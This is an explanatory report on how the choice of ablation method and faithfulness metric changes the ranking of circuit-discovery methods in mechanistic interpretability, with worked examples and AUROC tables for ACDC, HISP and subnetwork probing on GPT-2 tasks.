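# When Interpretability Methods Change Rank: How the Choice of Score Decides Which Method Looks Best

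## What is being ranked, and what the scores measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its output and what each part contributes. Researchers compare methods by numerical scores, and the ranking can depend on how they set up the test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms that search a language model for the parts behind one behavior, and checked the results against an answer earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The paper's own algorithm, ACDC, scored 0.869 and an older one, HISP, scored 0.789 when the search switched parts off by replacing their values with values from another prompt. When the search used zeros instead, HISP scored higher, with 0.792 to ACDC's 0.539.

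This is a rank reversal, meaning that method A beats method B under one score or test condition and loses to it under another. Here the metric was the same and only the replacement values changed. HISP's score hardly changed, while ACDC's fell by more than a third.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each result in six ways because relying on a single score can reverse the order of methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a standard score can favor the worse of two results from the same search method, and that how often this happens depends on the choice of replacement values.

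### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small, the 117-million-parameter language model that the field usually studies, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP transforms the information at a single position. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, which later components use as input.

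The model is a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each edge carries one node's output into the input of a later node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the part of the model that produces a given behavior.

The behavior in the opening example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two further groups make scoring harder. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and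 backup name movers take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled.

Most tests also need a corrupted prompt, a changed version of the input that supplies replacement values. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar and leaves no right answer. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name. The choice matters because these tests find only parts that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. A head that responds to the fact that a name comes next would look unimportant under either corruption, since the original and corrupted prompts both call for a name.

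### Four ways to ablate

To ablate an activation (the vector of numbers that a node puts out) is to replace it so as to remove its information. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behavior survives. There are four common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues call this value arbitrary: later nodes may depend on the average activation as a built-in offset, so a zero can do damage that has nothing to do with lost information.
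- Mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues average over the three-name prompts. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over those would preserve that clue.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, usually the matching corrupted one. Some papers reserve "resample" for a random prompt and call the matched version counterfactual ablation.
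- Optimal ablation uses a learned constant, chosen to keep the ablated model's output as close as possible to the full model's. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced it.

Li and Janson justify optimal ablation by arguing that a replacement value does two kinds of damage. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Zero, mean, random-resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the activation held about the prompt, so any loss beyond that of optimal ablation comes from spoofing. On IOI, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By this argument, most of the importance measured with zero ablation is spoofing caused by the zero value.

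### Scores for a circuit

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

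Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is an output measure such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the model's. That is also its faithfulness if the fully ablated model has no preference between the names. If the corruption instead made the ablated model favor "John" by 3.56, a circuit with the same 3.10 would score 0.94.

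Faithfulness scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may outperform the full model and score above 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that some circuits score 0 or below, no better than the fully ablated model, even on the data used to find them. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores: CPR, which rewards strong task performance, and CMD, which penalizes any distance from the full model.

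Scores also depend on how the ratio is combined across prompts, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains. One can average the ratios from each prompt, or pool them by summing the numerators and denominators separately and then dividing. Suppose the denominator is 4 on one prompt and 0.2 on another. Circuit A recovers 3.6 and 0, and circuit B recovers 3.0 and 0.2. The average ratio is 0.45 for A and 0.88 for B, so B ranks higher. The pooled ratio is 0.86 for A and 0.76 for B, so A ranks higher. The paper prefers pooling because search methods also sum over prompts, and because tiny denominators produce extreme ratios that do not reflect serious defects in the circuit.

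KL divergence compares whole probability distributions instead of two tokens:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

with $P$ the full model's probabilities for the next token and $Q$ the circuit's. It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the logit difference alone but can change the KL divergence. In the other direction, an ablation that merely damages the model can lower the logit of "John" and so raise the logit difference.

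Experts disagree about which measure to trust. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) trusts the logit difference most where measures conflict, although Heimersheim is an author of both papers. The terminology can also be confusing, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence itself, so a lower score is better.

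Structural overlap ignores the output and counts how many nodes or edges of a reference circuit a candidate recovers. As a search method's threshold loosens, its circuit includes more reference edges (true positives) and more other edges (false positives). AUROC is the area under the curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect recovery. The opening figures are AUROCs over the edges of the IOI circuit that was found by hand. Conmy and colleagues caution that this circuit probably includes superfluous edges and misses some important ones.

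High overlap does not guarantee high faithfulness, because a few edges can matter far more than the rest. Hanna and colleagues found that the edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial. They also compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems). The circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, which is the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either circuit. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

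### How the search methods choose edges

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output, ablating each node's incoming edges one at a time. If ablating an edge raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes that edge permanently. Each trial requires a run of the model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the result of every trial at once. Let $z$ be the activation an edge carries on the original prompt and $z'$ the one on the corrupted prompt. The edge's score is

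$$(z' - z)^\top \nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving node's input. This is the size of the step times the slope at its start. Two forward runs and one backward run suffice for all edges, and the method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. HISP, from the opening example, works in much the same way on nodes.

The estimate can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and real ablation effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its loss, because on the unablated model the divergence is at its minimum of 0 and every gradient is therefore zero.

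Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors the model first turns the tokens into. Their experiments use five points. Averaging detects an edge whose gradient is near zero at the original prompt but large further along the line, and it makes KL divergence usable.

Mask learning adjusts all parts together. Each part gets a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent tunes the numbers to preserve the behavior while a penalty pushes them toward 0. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. Subnetwork probing, a mask-learning method introduced in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), originally replaced individual weights with zeros. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to replace activations with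 those from corrupted prompts.

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if it alone were ablated, which can be misleading when the model has redundant components. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. Mask learning avoids this assumption, but it optimizes one output measure under one type of ablation, so it has an advantage in tests that use the same measure and ablation. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar effect in EAP, as they had expected. Circuits found with corrupted-prompt ablation beat those found with mean or optimal ablation in a test that also used corrupted prompts.

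### Features, explanations and probes

Other methods look for concepts inside activations and have their own scores. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sparse sum of learned directions, whose coefficients are called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. An automated explanation is a language model's description of a neuron or latent, and researchers score it by how well it predicts activations or effects.

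A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

### Comparing two orderings

Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Kendall's tau counts pairs. Among $n$ methods there are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Let $a$ be the number that both scores put in the same order and $d$ the number they order differently. Then $\tau = (a - d)/N$. Without ties $a = N - d$, so

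$$\tau = \frac{N - 2d}{N} = 1 - 2\,\frac{d}{N}$$

or 1 minus twice the share of pairs ordered differently. Both coefficients run from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order).

Conmy and colleagues also compared a third method, subnetwork probing. Under resample ablation, ACDC ranked first, subnetwork probing second and HISP third. Under zero ablation, HISP ranked first, ACDC second and subnetwork probing third. Two of the three pairs switched order, so tau is −1/3 (Spearman gives −0.5). This is weak evidence on its own, because half of all possible orders of three methods differ from any given order on at least two pairs.

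Rank correlations are more informative on long lists. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs by their importance for IOI under each type of ablation. The correlation with the ranking from matched corrupted prompts was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for random resampling and 0.907 for optimal. The choice of ablation therefore changes the ranking of components even before search methods are compared.

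Scoring a ranking over a long list can also mislead, because most of the entries may not matter. EAP's ranking of all edges had a higher Kendall correlation with real ablation effects than EAP-IG's, but Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG's circuits more faithful on several tasks. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges.

### Reversal or noise

In a reversal, each method leads under one of the two conditions, and both leads are larger than chance variation would produce. A clear win under one condition and a near tie under the other is not a reversal. A bootstrap can check for this by drawing new prompt sets from the original one with replacement, running both methods on each, and recording the gap between their scores. If nearly all the gaps are positive under one condition and nearly all are negative under the other, chance in sampling the prompts is unlikely to explain the reversal.

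Few papers do this. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write that circuit results seldom come with uncertainty estimates. They reran EAP-type searches on 100 bootstrap samples, also varied prompts and settings, and found that small changes gave very different circuits. Unstable circuits do not necessarily mean unstable rankings, since two different circuits can score alike. Judging whether a ranking is stable requires the spread of the gap between methods' scores.

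Comparing circuits with random ones can show that they perform better than chance, but not which of two good methods is better. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, all 75 circuits beat 100 random edge sets of equal size. Repeated runs are more informative. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran four methods with 30 random seeds on each of 14 tasks and compared only circuits of equal size from the same method, so differences in size or method cannot explain the misrankings it found.

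The evidence for the ACDC reversal is weaker. Conmy and colleagues report single values without intervals, from 50 prompts built on one template. HISP leads by 0.253 under zero ablation, and ACDC leads by 0.080 under resample ablation. Counting nodes instead of edges gives a gap of about 0.21 in each direction. This supports the reversal, but it isn't an independent replication because it uses the same prompts. The reversal is probably real for that template, but we don't know whether it would hold for another.

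## Formal reasons why two sound scores can order methods differently

Two scores can each correctly measure something worth knowing and still rank two circuits in opposite orders, as small calculations can show. So a reversal that survives a bootstrap doesn't mean that one of the scores is faulty.

### When two scores must agree

Let $f$ and $g$ be two scores for a fixed set of candidate circuits, where higher is better on both. The scores rank the circuits the same way if, for all circuits $A$ and $B$, $f(A) > f(B)$ exactly when $g(A) > g(B)$. This holds if and only if $g = h(f)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$.

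If $g(A) = h(f(A))$ for every candidate $A$ and $h$ is strictly increasing, then $f$ and $g$ order every pair alike, because a strictly increasing function preserves order. Conversely, suppose $f$ and $g$ order every pair alike. If $f(A) = f(B)$, neither candidate leads on $f$, so neither leads on $g$, and $g(A) = g(B)$. Each value of $f$ therefore corresponds to exactly one value of $g$, so we can define $h$ by $h(f(A)) = g(A)$. This $h$ is strictly increasing because $g(A) > g(B)$ whenever $f(A) > f(B)$.

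Some pairs of scores meet this condition. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) lists several, including the F-measure and Jaccard's coefficient, both of which can compare a circuit with a reference circuit. If the two circuits share $T$ edges and $E$ edges appear in only one of them, then $J = T/(T+E)$ and $F = 2T/(2T+E)$. Therefore $J = F/(2-F)$, which increases with $F$, so both scores rank circuits in the same order.

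The F-measure and the Jaccard coefficient always order two methods the same way on a single task, but their averages over several tasks can order them differently. Suppose method A gets F-measures of 0.90 and 0.30 on two tasks and method B gets 0.62 on both. B has the higher average F-measure (0.62 to 0.60), but A has the higher average Jaccard coefficient (0.50 to 0.45).

Where the condition fails, the two scores may disagree only in that one ties methods the other separates. On a single prompt with two possible answers, accuracy is 1 whenever the logit difference is positive. Accuracy then ties many circuits that the logit difference separates, but it never reverses the order of a pair. Following Huang and Ling, *Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020* (2021) calls two measures consistent if they never strictly reverse a pair, and calls one more discriminating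 if it separates candidates that the other ties.

### Logit difference against KL divergence

Consider a model with only three possible next tokens: the correct name, the wrong name and some other word.

| | Logits (correct, wrong, other) | Probabilities | Error in logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | – | – |
| Circuit A | 2, 0, 4 | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 0 | 1.90 |
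| Circuit B | 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.715, 0.263, 0.022 | 1 | 0.07 |

The KL values are in nats because they use natural logarithms. Circuit A reproduces the model's logit difference of 2 exactly, yet it would nearly always output the other word. Circuit B produces only half that difference but still behaves much like the model. Both scores are correct, but logit difference ranks A higher and KL divergence ranks B higher.

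The two scores give different weights to pairs of tokens. Let $\delta_t$ be the circuit's logit for token $t$ minus the model's, and $p_t$ the model's probability for that token. For small changes,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

so each pair counts in proportion to the product of its probabilities, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains. The logit difference puts all its weight on one pair and none on the rest. In circuit A that pair doesn't change at all, and the whole divergence comes from the two pairs that include the other word. (The changes in A are too large for the formula to be accurate. It gives 0.28 for A and 0.05 for B, which is at least the right order.)

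Probability weighting also makes KL divergence insensitive where the model is confident. With only two tokens, lowering the logit difference from 10 to 8 gives a divergence of about 0.0002, while lowering it from 1 to −1 gives 0.46, although both are drops of 2 logits. A circuit that fails on confident prompts can therefore do well on KL divergence and badly on logit difference.

The arguments for each score follow from these weights. Conmy and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, so it applies to any next-token task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* favors the logit difference partly because a component typically adds the same amount to it whatever the other components do, while the component's effect on a probability depends heavily on its starting value. The guide also notes that KL divergence picks up much variation that the researcher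 may not care about. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that rounding in Pythia-160M, a small language model, turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros. This made the KL divergence infinite, and circuits with infinite divergence all tie for last place.

The logit difference seems the better match for a claim about how the model chooses between two names, given that it will output a name. If the claim is that the circuit produces the behavior, circuit A clearly fails, and only KL divergence detects the failure.

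### Ratio of means against mean of ratios

The pooled ratio (the ratio of means) and the average of the per-prompt ratios (the mean of ratios) can rank two circuits differently even when no denominator is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 1, and the fully ablated model's logit difference is 0 on both. Circuit A recovers 10 and 0, and circuit B recovers 7 and 1. The ratio of means is 10/11 = 0.91 for A and 8/11 = 0.73 for B. The mean of ratios is 0.50 for A and 0.85 for B.

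Let $m_i$ be the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $r_i$ the share of it that the circuit recovers. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \bar r + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, r)}{\bar m}$$

where bars denote means over the prompts. The ratio of means is thus the mean of ratios plus a bonus for doing well where the model's preference is strong. The bonus is +0.41 for A and −0.12 for B, which is more than enough to overturn B's lead.

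*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls the two forms the inner and the outer expectation, and defines both as distances from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. The inner form pools the prompts, then takes the distance of the ratio from 1. The outer form takes that distance on each prompt, then averages the distances. In the example, A scores better on the inner form (0.09, against 0.27 for B), and B scores better on the outer form (0.15, against 0.50 for A).

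The paper's first argument for the inner form is that search methods also sum over prompts. But the paper concedes that one could instead divide each prompt's measure by the model's value before searching, which would fit the outer form better. So the argument supports matching the score to the search rather than pooling in itself.

Evidence supports its second argument, about tiny denominators. In tests of subject-verb agreement on GPT-2 small, the distance for one prompt rose from 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit to around 80 with a larger one. Prompts where the full model had a weak preference tended to get the worst scores, even though the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there.

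The argument for the outer form, the mean of ratios, is that a circuit should match the model on individual prompts as well as in total. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed both forms for the hand-found IOI circuit and got substantially higher percentages from the mean of ratios. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. One prompt at 20,000% among 1,000 adds 20 percentage points to the average, so outliers could account for much of the gap. Miller and colleagues think the wide spread suggests that the circuit was at least partly optimized to balance very high scores against very low ones.

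Neither plain ratio detects such balancing. If the model's logit differences are 2 and 2 and a circuit's are 4 and 0, the ratio of means and the mean of ratios both equal 1. The outer form detects the balancing because it takes the distance on each prompt before averaging. The measure in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) also detects it, because it averages the distance between circuit and model over examples. That measure also avoids the problem of small denominators, because it doesn't divide by the model's value.

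Researchers who study citations have had the same dispute about how to combine a research group's papers when comparing their citations with the numbers expected in their fields. In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) give an example in which group A leads by 1.67 to 1.53 on the ratio of means, but group B leads by 1.70 to 1.50 on the mean of ratios. They then divide both the actual and the expected citations in one subfield by four. This changes neither group's performance relative to its field, and the mean of ratios stays the same, but B now leads on the ratio of means by 1.87 to 1.33. They take this as a reason to prefer the mean of ratios.

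They also accept that pooling is sometimes right. The European Union's income per person, for example, is its total income divided by its total population, and an unweighted average over countries would make little sense. *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010) defends pooling on similar grounds, as a measure of a group's whole output instead of its average paper. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) found that opinion had mostly moved toward the mean of ratios, though published counterarguments remained.

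The rescaling argument applies only partly to circuits. Citation habits differ between fields for reasons unrelated to quality, so a field's scale is close to arbitrary. But a logit difference of 10 instead of 1 on a prompt is a real difference in the model's behavior, which is a reason to give that prompt more weight. The argument is stronger for averages over tasks, especially if one task uses logit differences and another uses probabilities, because pooling those would let the choice of unit decide the ranking.

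### When a circuit overshoots

Suppose one circuit reaches 180% of the model's logit difference and another reaches 90%. The first ranks higher if a larger fraction is better (1.8 against 0.9), but the second ranks higher if the goal is to match the model's logit difference, because its error is 0.1 and the first circuit's is 0.8.

Closeness rises with the logit difference up to 100% and falls after that, so it isn't an increasing function of it. This gives an exact rule for reversals:

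- Two circuits below 100% keep the same order on both scores.
- Two different scores above 100% always swap.
- With one circuit on each side of 100%, they swap if their percentages add up to more than 200.

Overshoot is common enough to matter. When Conmy and colleagues modified an early version of ACDC to maximize the logit difference on IOI, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, or 42% to 141% of the 3.55 target. Miller and colleagues reported that the hand-found IOI circuit had a median well over 100% when they ablated edges instead of nodes and kept to the token positions the circuit specifies.

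Conmy and colleagues do not consider a circuit an accurate account of the model if it performs the task more strongly than the model does. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do and check arithmetic, accepts only circuits that score between 99% and 101% of the model's performance. But closeness to the model's score can be a poor target for a search. When Conmy and colleagues tried it with the logit difference, ACDC became unstable. Once a circuit scored above 100%, ACDC discarded components that it would have kept below 100%, so the result depended more on the order in which it tried the edges.

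A score of 100% can also be a coincidence. Suppose some components contribute +6 to the logit difference and others contribute −2, so the model's total is 4. A circuit with two thirds of the positive contribution and none of the negative components also totals 4, so it scores 100%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes this as an unsolved problem. If the aim is only to find components that help with the task, leaving out the negative ones is not a mistake, and a higher score is better, as it is with CPR.

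### Edges that matter only together

The same kind of disagreement can arise inside a search method, between the score it gives each edge and the score of the finished circuit. Let two edges carry values $x$ and $y$, each 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and let the output be

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Conmy and colleagues use this formula as a model of an OR gate. With both edges intact the output is 1. Ablating either one leaves it at 1, and ablating both brings it to 0. Each edge alone suffices, so a method that ablates one edge at a time gives both a score of 0. The gradient is also 0 when both edges are intact, so EAP does no better.

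Now add a third edge, $z$, which contributes an independent 0.1. The full model's output is 1.1.

| Circuit | Sum of its single-edge scores | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| $x$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| $x$ and $z$ | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A method allowed to keep only one edge picks $z$ and recovers 9% of the output, when $x$ would have recovered 91%. Each single-edge score correctly measures the effect of removing one edge from an intact model, but the circuit's score depends on removing many at once.

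Denoising reverses the procedure by starting from the ablated model and restoring one edge at a time, but it makes a different error. $x$ and $y$ each score 1 and $z$ scores 0.1, so a method limited to two edges picks $x$ and $y$, which give an output of 1.0, even though $x$ and $z$ would give 1.1. EAP-IG's averaging also gives the redundant edges nonzero scores. If $x$ and $y$ move together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each edge scores 0.5. Both still rank above $z$, so the method still misses the best two-edge circuit.

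Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, state this more generally. They divide circuits into AND gates, OR gates and gates that add their inputs. Ablating from an intact model can recover all of an AND gate but not all of an OR gate, and restoring into an ablated model does the opposite. They also compare faithfulness with completeness, which measures how badly the model performs once the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs one edge from each OR gate, but the smallest with the best completeness needs all of them. In the table, the circuit of $x$ and $z$ is more faithful (1.1 against 1.0), but the circuit of $x$ and $y$ is more complete, because removing it leaves only 0.1.

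Methods differ in how they handle OR gates. In a toy transformer with an OR gate, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC kept one of the two inputs and HISP kept neither. ACDC ablates edges cumulatively, so once it has removed one input, the other becomes essential.

Redundancy in real models is usually partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites an estimate that backup components compensate for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a component that contributes 1.0 would score 0.3 when ablated alone and rank below a component with no backup that contributes 0.4.

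Single ablations can also overrate components. In a post from the MATS research program, Niels and Iván describe a model in which node A does the whole task and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing only one of these two ruins the output, so each looks essential, but removing both changes nothing.

### How often reversals occur, and which score is right

The proof shows when two scores must order some pair of possible candidates differently, but not that a real comparison contains such a pair. A search method may never produce anything like circuit A in the KL example, and a benchmark with five methods has only ten pairs that could be reversed. A circuit that copied the model's logits on every prompt would get the best possible value on KL divergence and on every closeness score above, so disagreements among those scores come from how they measure departures from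 the model's logits.

How often two scores order methods differently has to be measured. One way is Huang and Ling's degree of consistency, which *Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020* describes as the share of pairs ordered by one measure that the other orders the same way. Without ties, it gives the same information as Kendall's tau. The size of the gaps between scores also matters. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) compared five classifiers on four measures and found that no two measures gave the same order, but one of the swaps depends on the difference between scores of 0.7343 and 0.7339, which could easily be chance.

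*Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) shows that some common classifier scores violate basic axioms for ranking, which is a reason not to rank with them. The choice among the many remaining scores can't be settled by mathematics alone, because it depends on how much each kind of outcome matters to the user. Researchers often leave that unstated. The paper cites an analysis of 150 biomedical image-analysis competitions in which the organizers justified their scores in only 23% of cases.

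## Comparisons with circuits found by hand

Structural overlap with hand-found circuits was the main test of search methods in 2023, and papers still use it. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports how much of the hand-found IOI circuit its new method recovers, and argues that this recovery makes the method more credible on tasks with no reference circuit. But the test's rankings of methods have been unstable, partly because of choices within the searches and partly because the reference circuits are unreliable.

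### ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing

Conmy and colleagues used IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, three language tasks with published circuits. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a two-digit number above 17. In Docstring, a four-layer attention-only model completes the documentation of a Python function and has to choose the next argument's name. Conmy and colleagues wrote out each published circuit as a list of edges, with 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for Greater-Than and 37 for Docstring.

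They then ran ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing (SP) on each task, varying the setting that controls circuit size to compute the AUROC. They ran the searches with two output measures, KL divergence and the task's own measure (a logit difference, or for Greater-Than a difference in probability), and with two replacement values, corrupted-prompt activations and zeros. They scored both nodes and edges because SP and HISP choose nodes while ACDC chooses edges. Bold marks the highest score among the three methods.

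| Task | Search measure | Replacement | ACDC edges | HISP edges | SP edges | ACDC nodes | HISP nodes | SP nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | corrupted | **0.869** | 0.789 | 0.823 | **0.880** | 0.668 | 0.842 |
| IOI | KL | zero | 0.539 | **0.792** | 0.486 | 0.458 | **0.671** | 0.605 |
| IOI | task | corrupted | 0.589 | **0.836** | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.728 | **0.797** |
| IOI | task | zero | 0.447 | **0.836** | 0.393 | 0.424 | **0.728** | 0.479 |
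| Greater-Than | KL | corrupted | **0.853** | 0.693 | 0.806 | **0.890** | 0.642 | 0.827 |
| Greater-Than | KL | zero | **0.701** | 0.693 | 0.163 | **0.887** | 0.642 | 0.134 |
| Greater-Than | task | corrupted | 0.461 | 0.706 | **0.812** | 0.766 | 0.631 | **0.811** |
| Greater-Than | task | zero | 0.491 | **0.706** | 0.639 | **0.783** | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Docstring | KL | corrupted | **0.982** | 0.805 | 0.937 | **0.950** | 0.881 | 0.928 |
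| Docstring | KL | zero | **0.906** | 0.805 | 0.428 | 0.837 | **0.881** | 0.420 |
| Docstring | task | corrupted | **0.972** | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.889 | **0.941** |
| Docstring | task | zero | **0.929** | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.825 | **0.889** | 0.398 |

With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, the settings Conmy and colleagues recommend, ACDC leads all six comparisons. In the other eighteen, ACDC leads six, HISP leads eight and SP leads four. A few of these leads are too small to mean anything, such as SP's 0.003 lead over ACDC on Docstring nodes.

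Ten of HISP's twelve scores under zero ablation match its scores with corrupted prompts to three decimals, although the paper gives a different formula for zero ablation, which should have reordered at least some nodes. Perhaps both conditions used nearly the same importance scores. HISP also relies, like EAP, on a gradient that is zero for KL divergence, so the paper's description of the method does not explain where its KL ranking comes from.

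This weakens the report's opening example, in which HISP overtook ACDC under zero ablation. If HISP's scores did not use zeros, the example compared the two methods under different ablations.

Comparing only ACDC with SP avoids both problems, and the order still changes. With corrupted prompts and KL divergence, ACDC leads by 0.046 on IOI edges and 0.047 on Greater-Than edges. When the searches use the task's own measure instead, SP leads by 0.118 on IOI edges and 0.351 on Greater-Than edges. The evidence that the ablation alone reverses the order on IOI is more mixed, because SP overtakes ACDC under zero ablation on nodes but not on edges.

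Replacing activations with zeros can also raise ACDC's score. Conmy and colleagues also tested two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. On the one that reverses a list, ACDC's edge AUROC rose from 0.200 with corrupted activations to 1.000 with zeros, while HISP's stayed at 0.577. Switching to zeros therefore moved ACDC from behind HISP to ahead of it, the opposite of what happened on IOI.

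### What the area under the curve hides

At small sizes, ACDC's circuits agreed very well with the references. One run on IOI kept nine heads, all among the 26 found by hand. One run on Greater-Than kept 68 edges, all of which were in the hand-found circuit. The AUROC gives such circuits little weight because it covers the whole range of sizes. Conmy and colleagues say that circuits with more than 10% of the model's edges probably matter little for circuit discovery, but make up most of the points on their curves.

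The area under the curve also depends on how the points are joined. Between one circuit and the next, the true positive rate is held at the lower value, which turns the curve into a staircase. Suppose a search returns a single circuit with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The staircase has an area of 0.72, but straight lines through the same point would give 0.85. HISP loses little area this way because it can produce a circuit of every possible size, whereas ACDC and SP produce only as many circuits as the settings tried. SP's score of 0.163 on Greater-Than may partly reflect a sweep that produced few useful circuits, so it does not necessarily mean that SP tended to select the wrong edges.

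The choice of search measure has a clearer effect on the negative name movers. Removing these heads raises the logit difference, so a search that maximizes it will discard them, and ACDC did not find them with that measure at any threshold. It did find them with KL divergence, because that measure counts any change in the output as a loss, but only at a very low threshold. At that threshold, the circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that the hand-found circuit lacks. Conmy and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of methods that optimize a single measure.

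### EAP against ACDC

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues reported that EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on average. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence scored higher on the third. Since ACDC had already outperformed HISP and SP, they concluded that EAP outperformed all previous methods.

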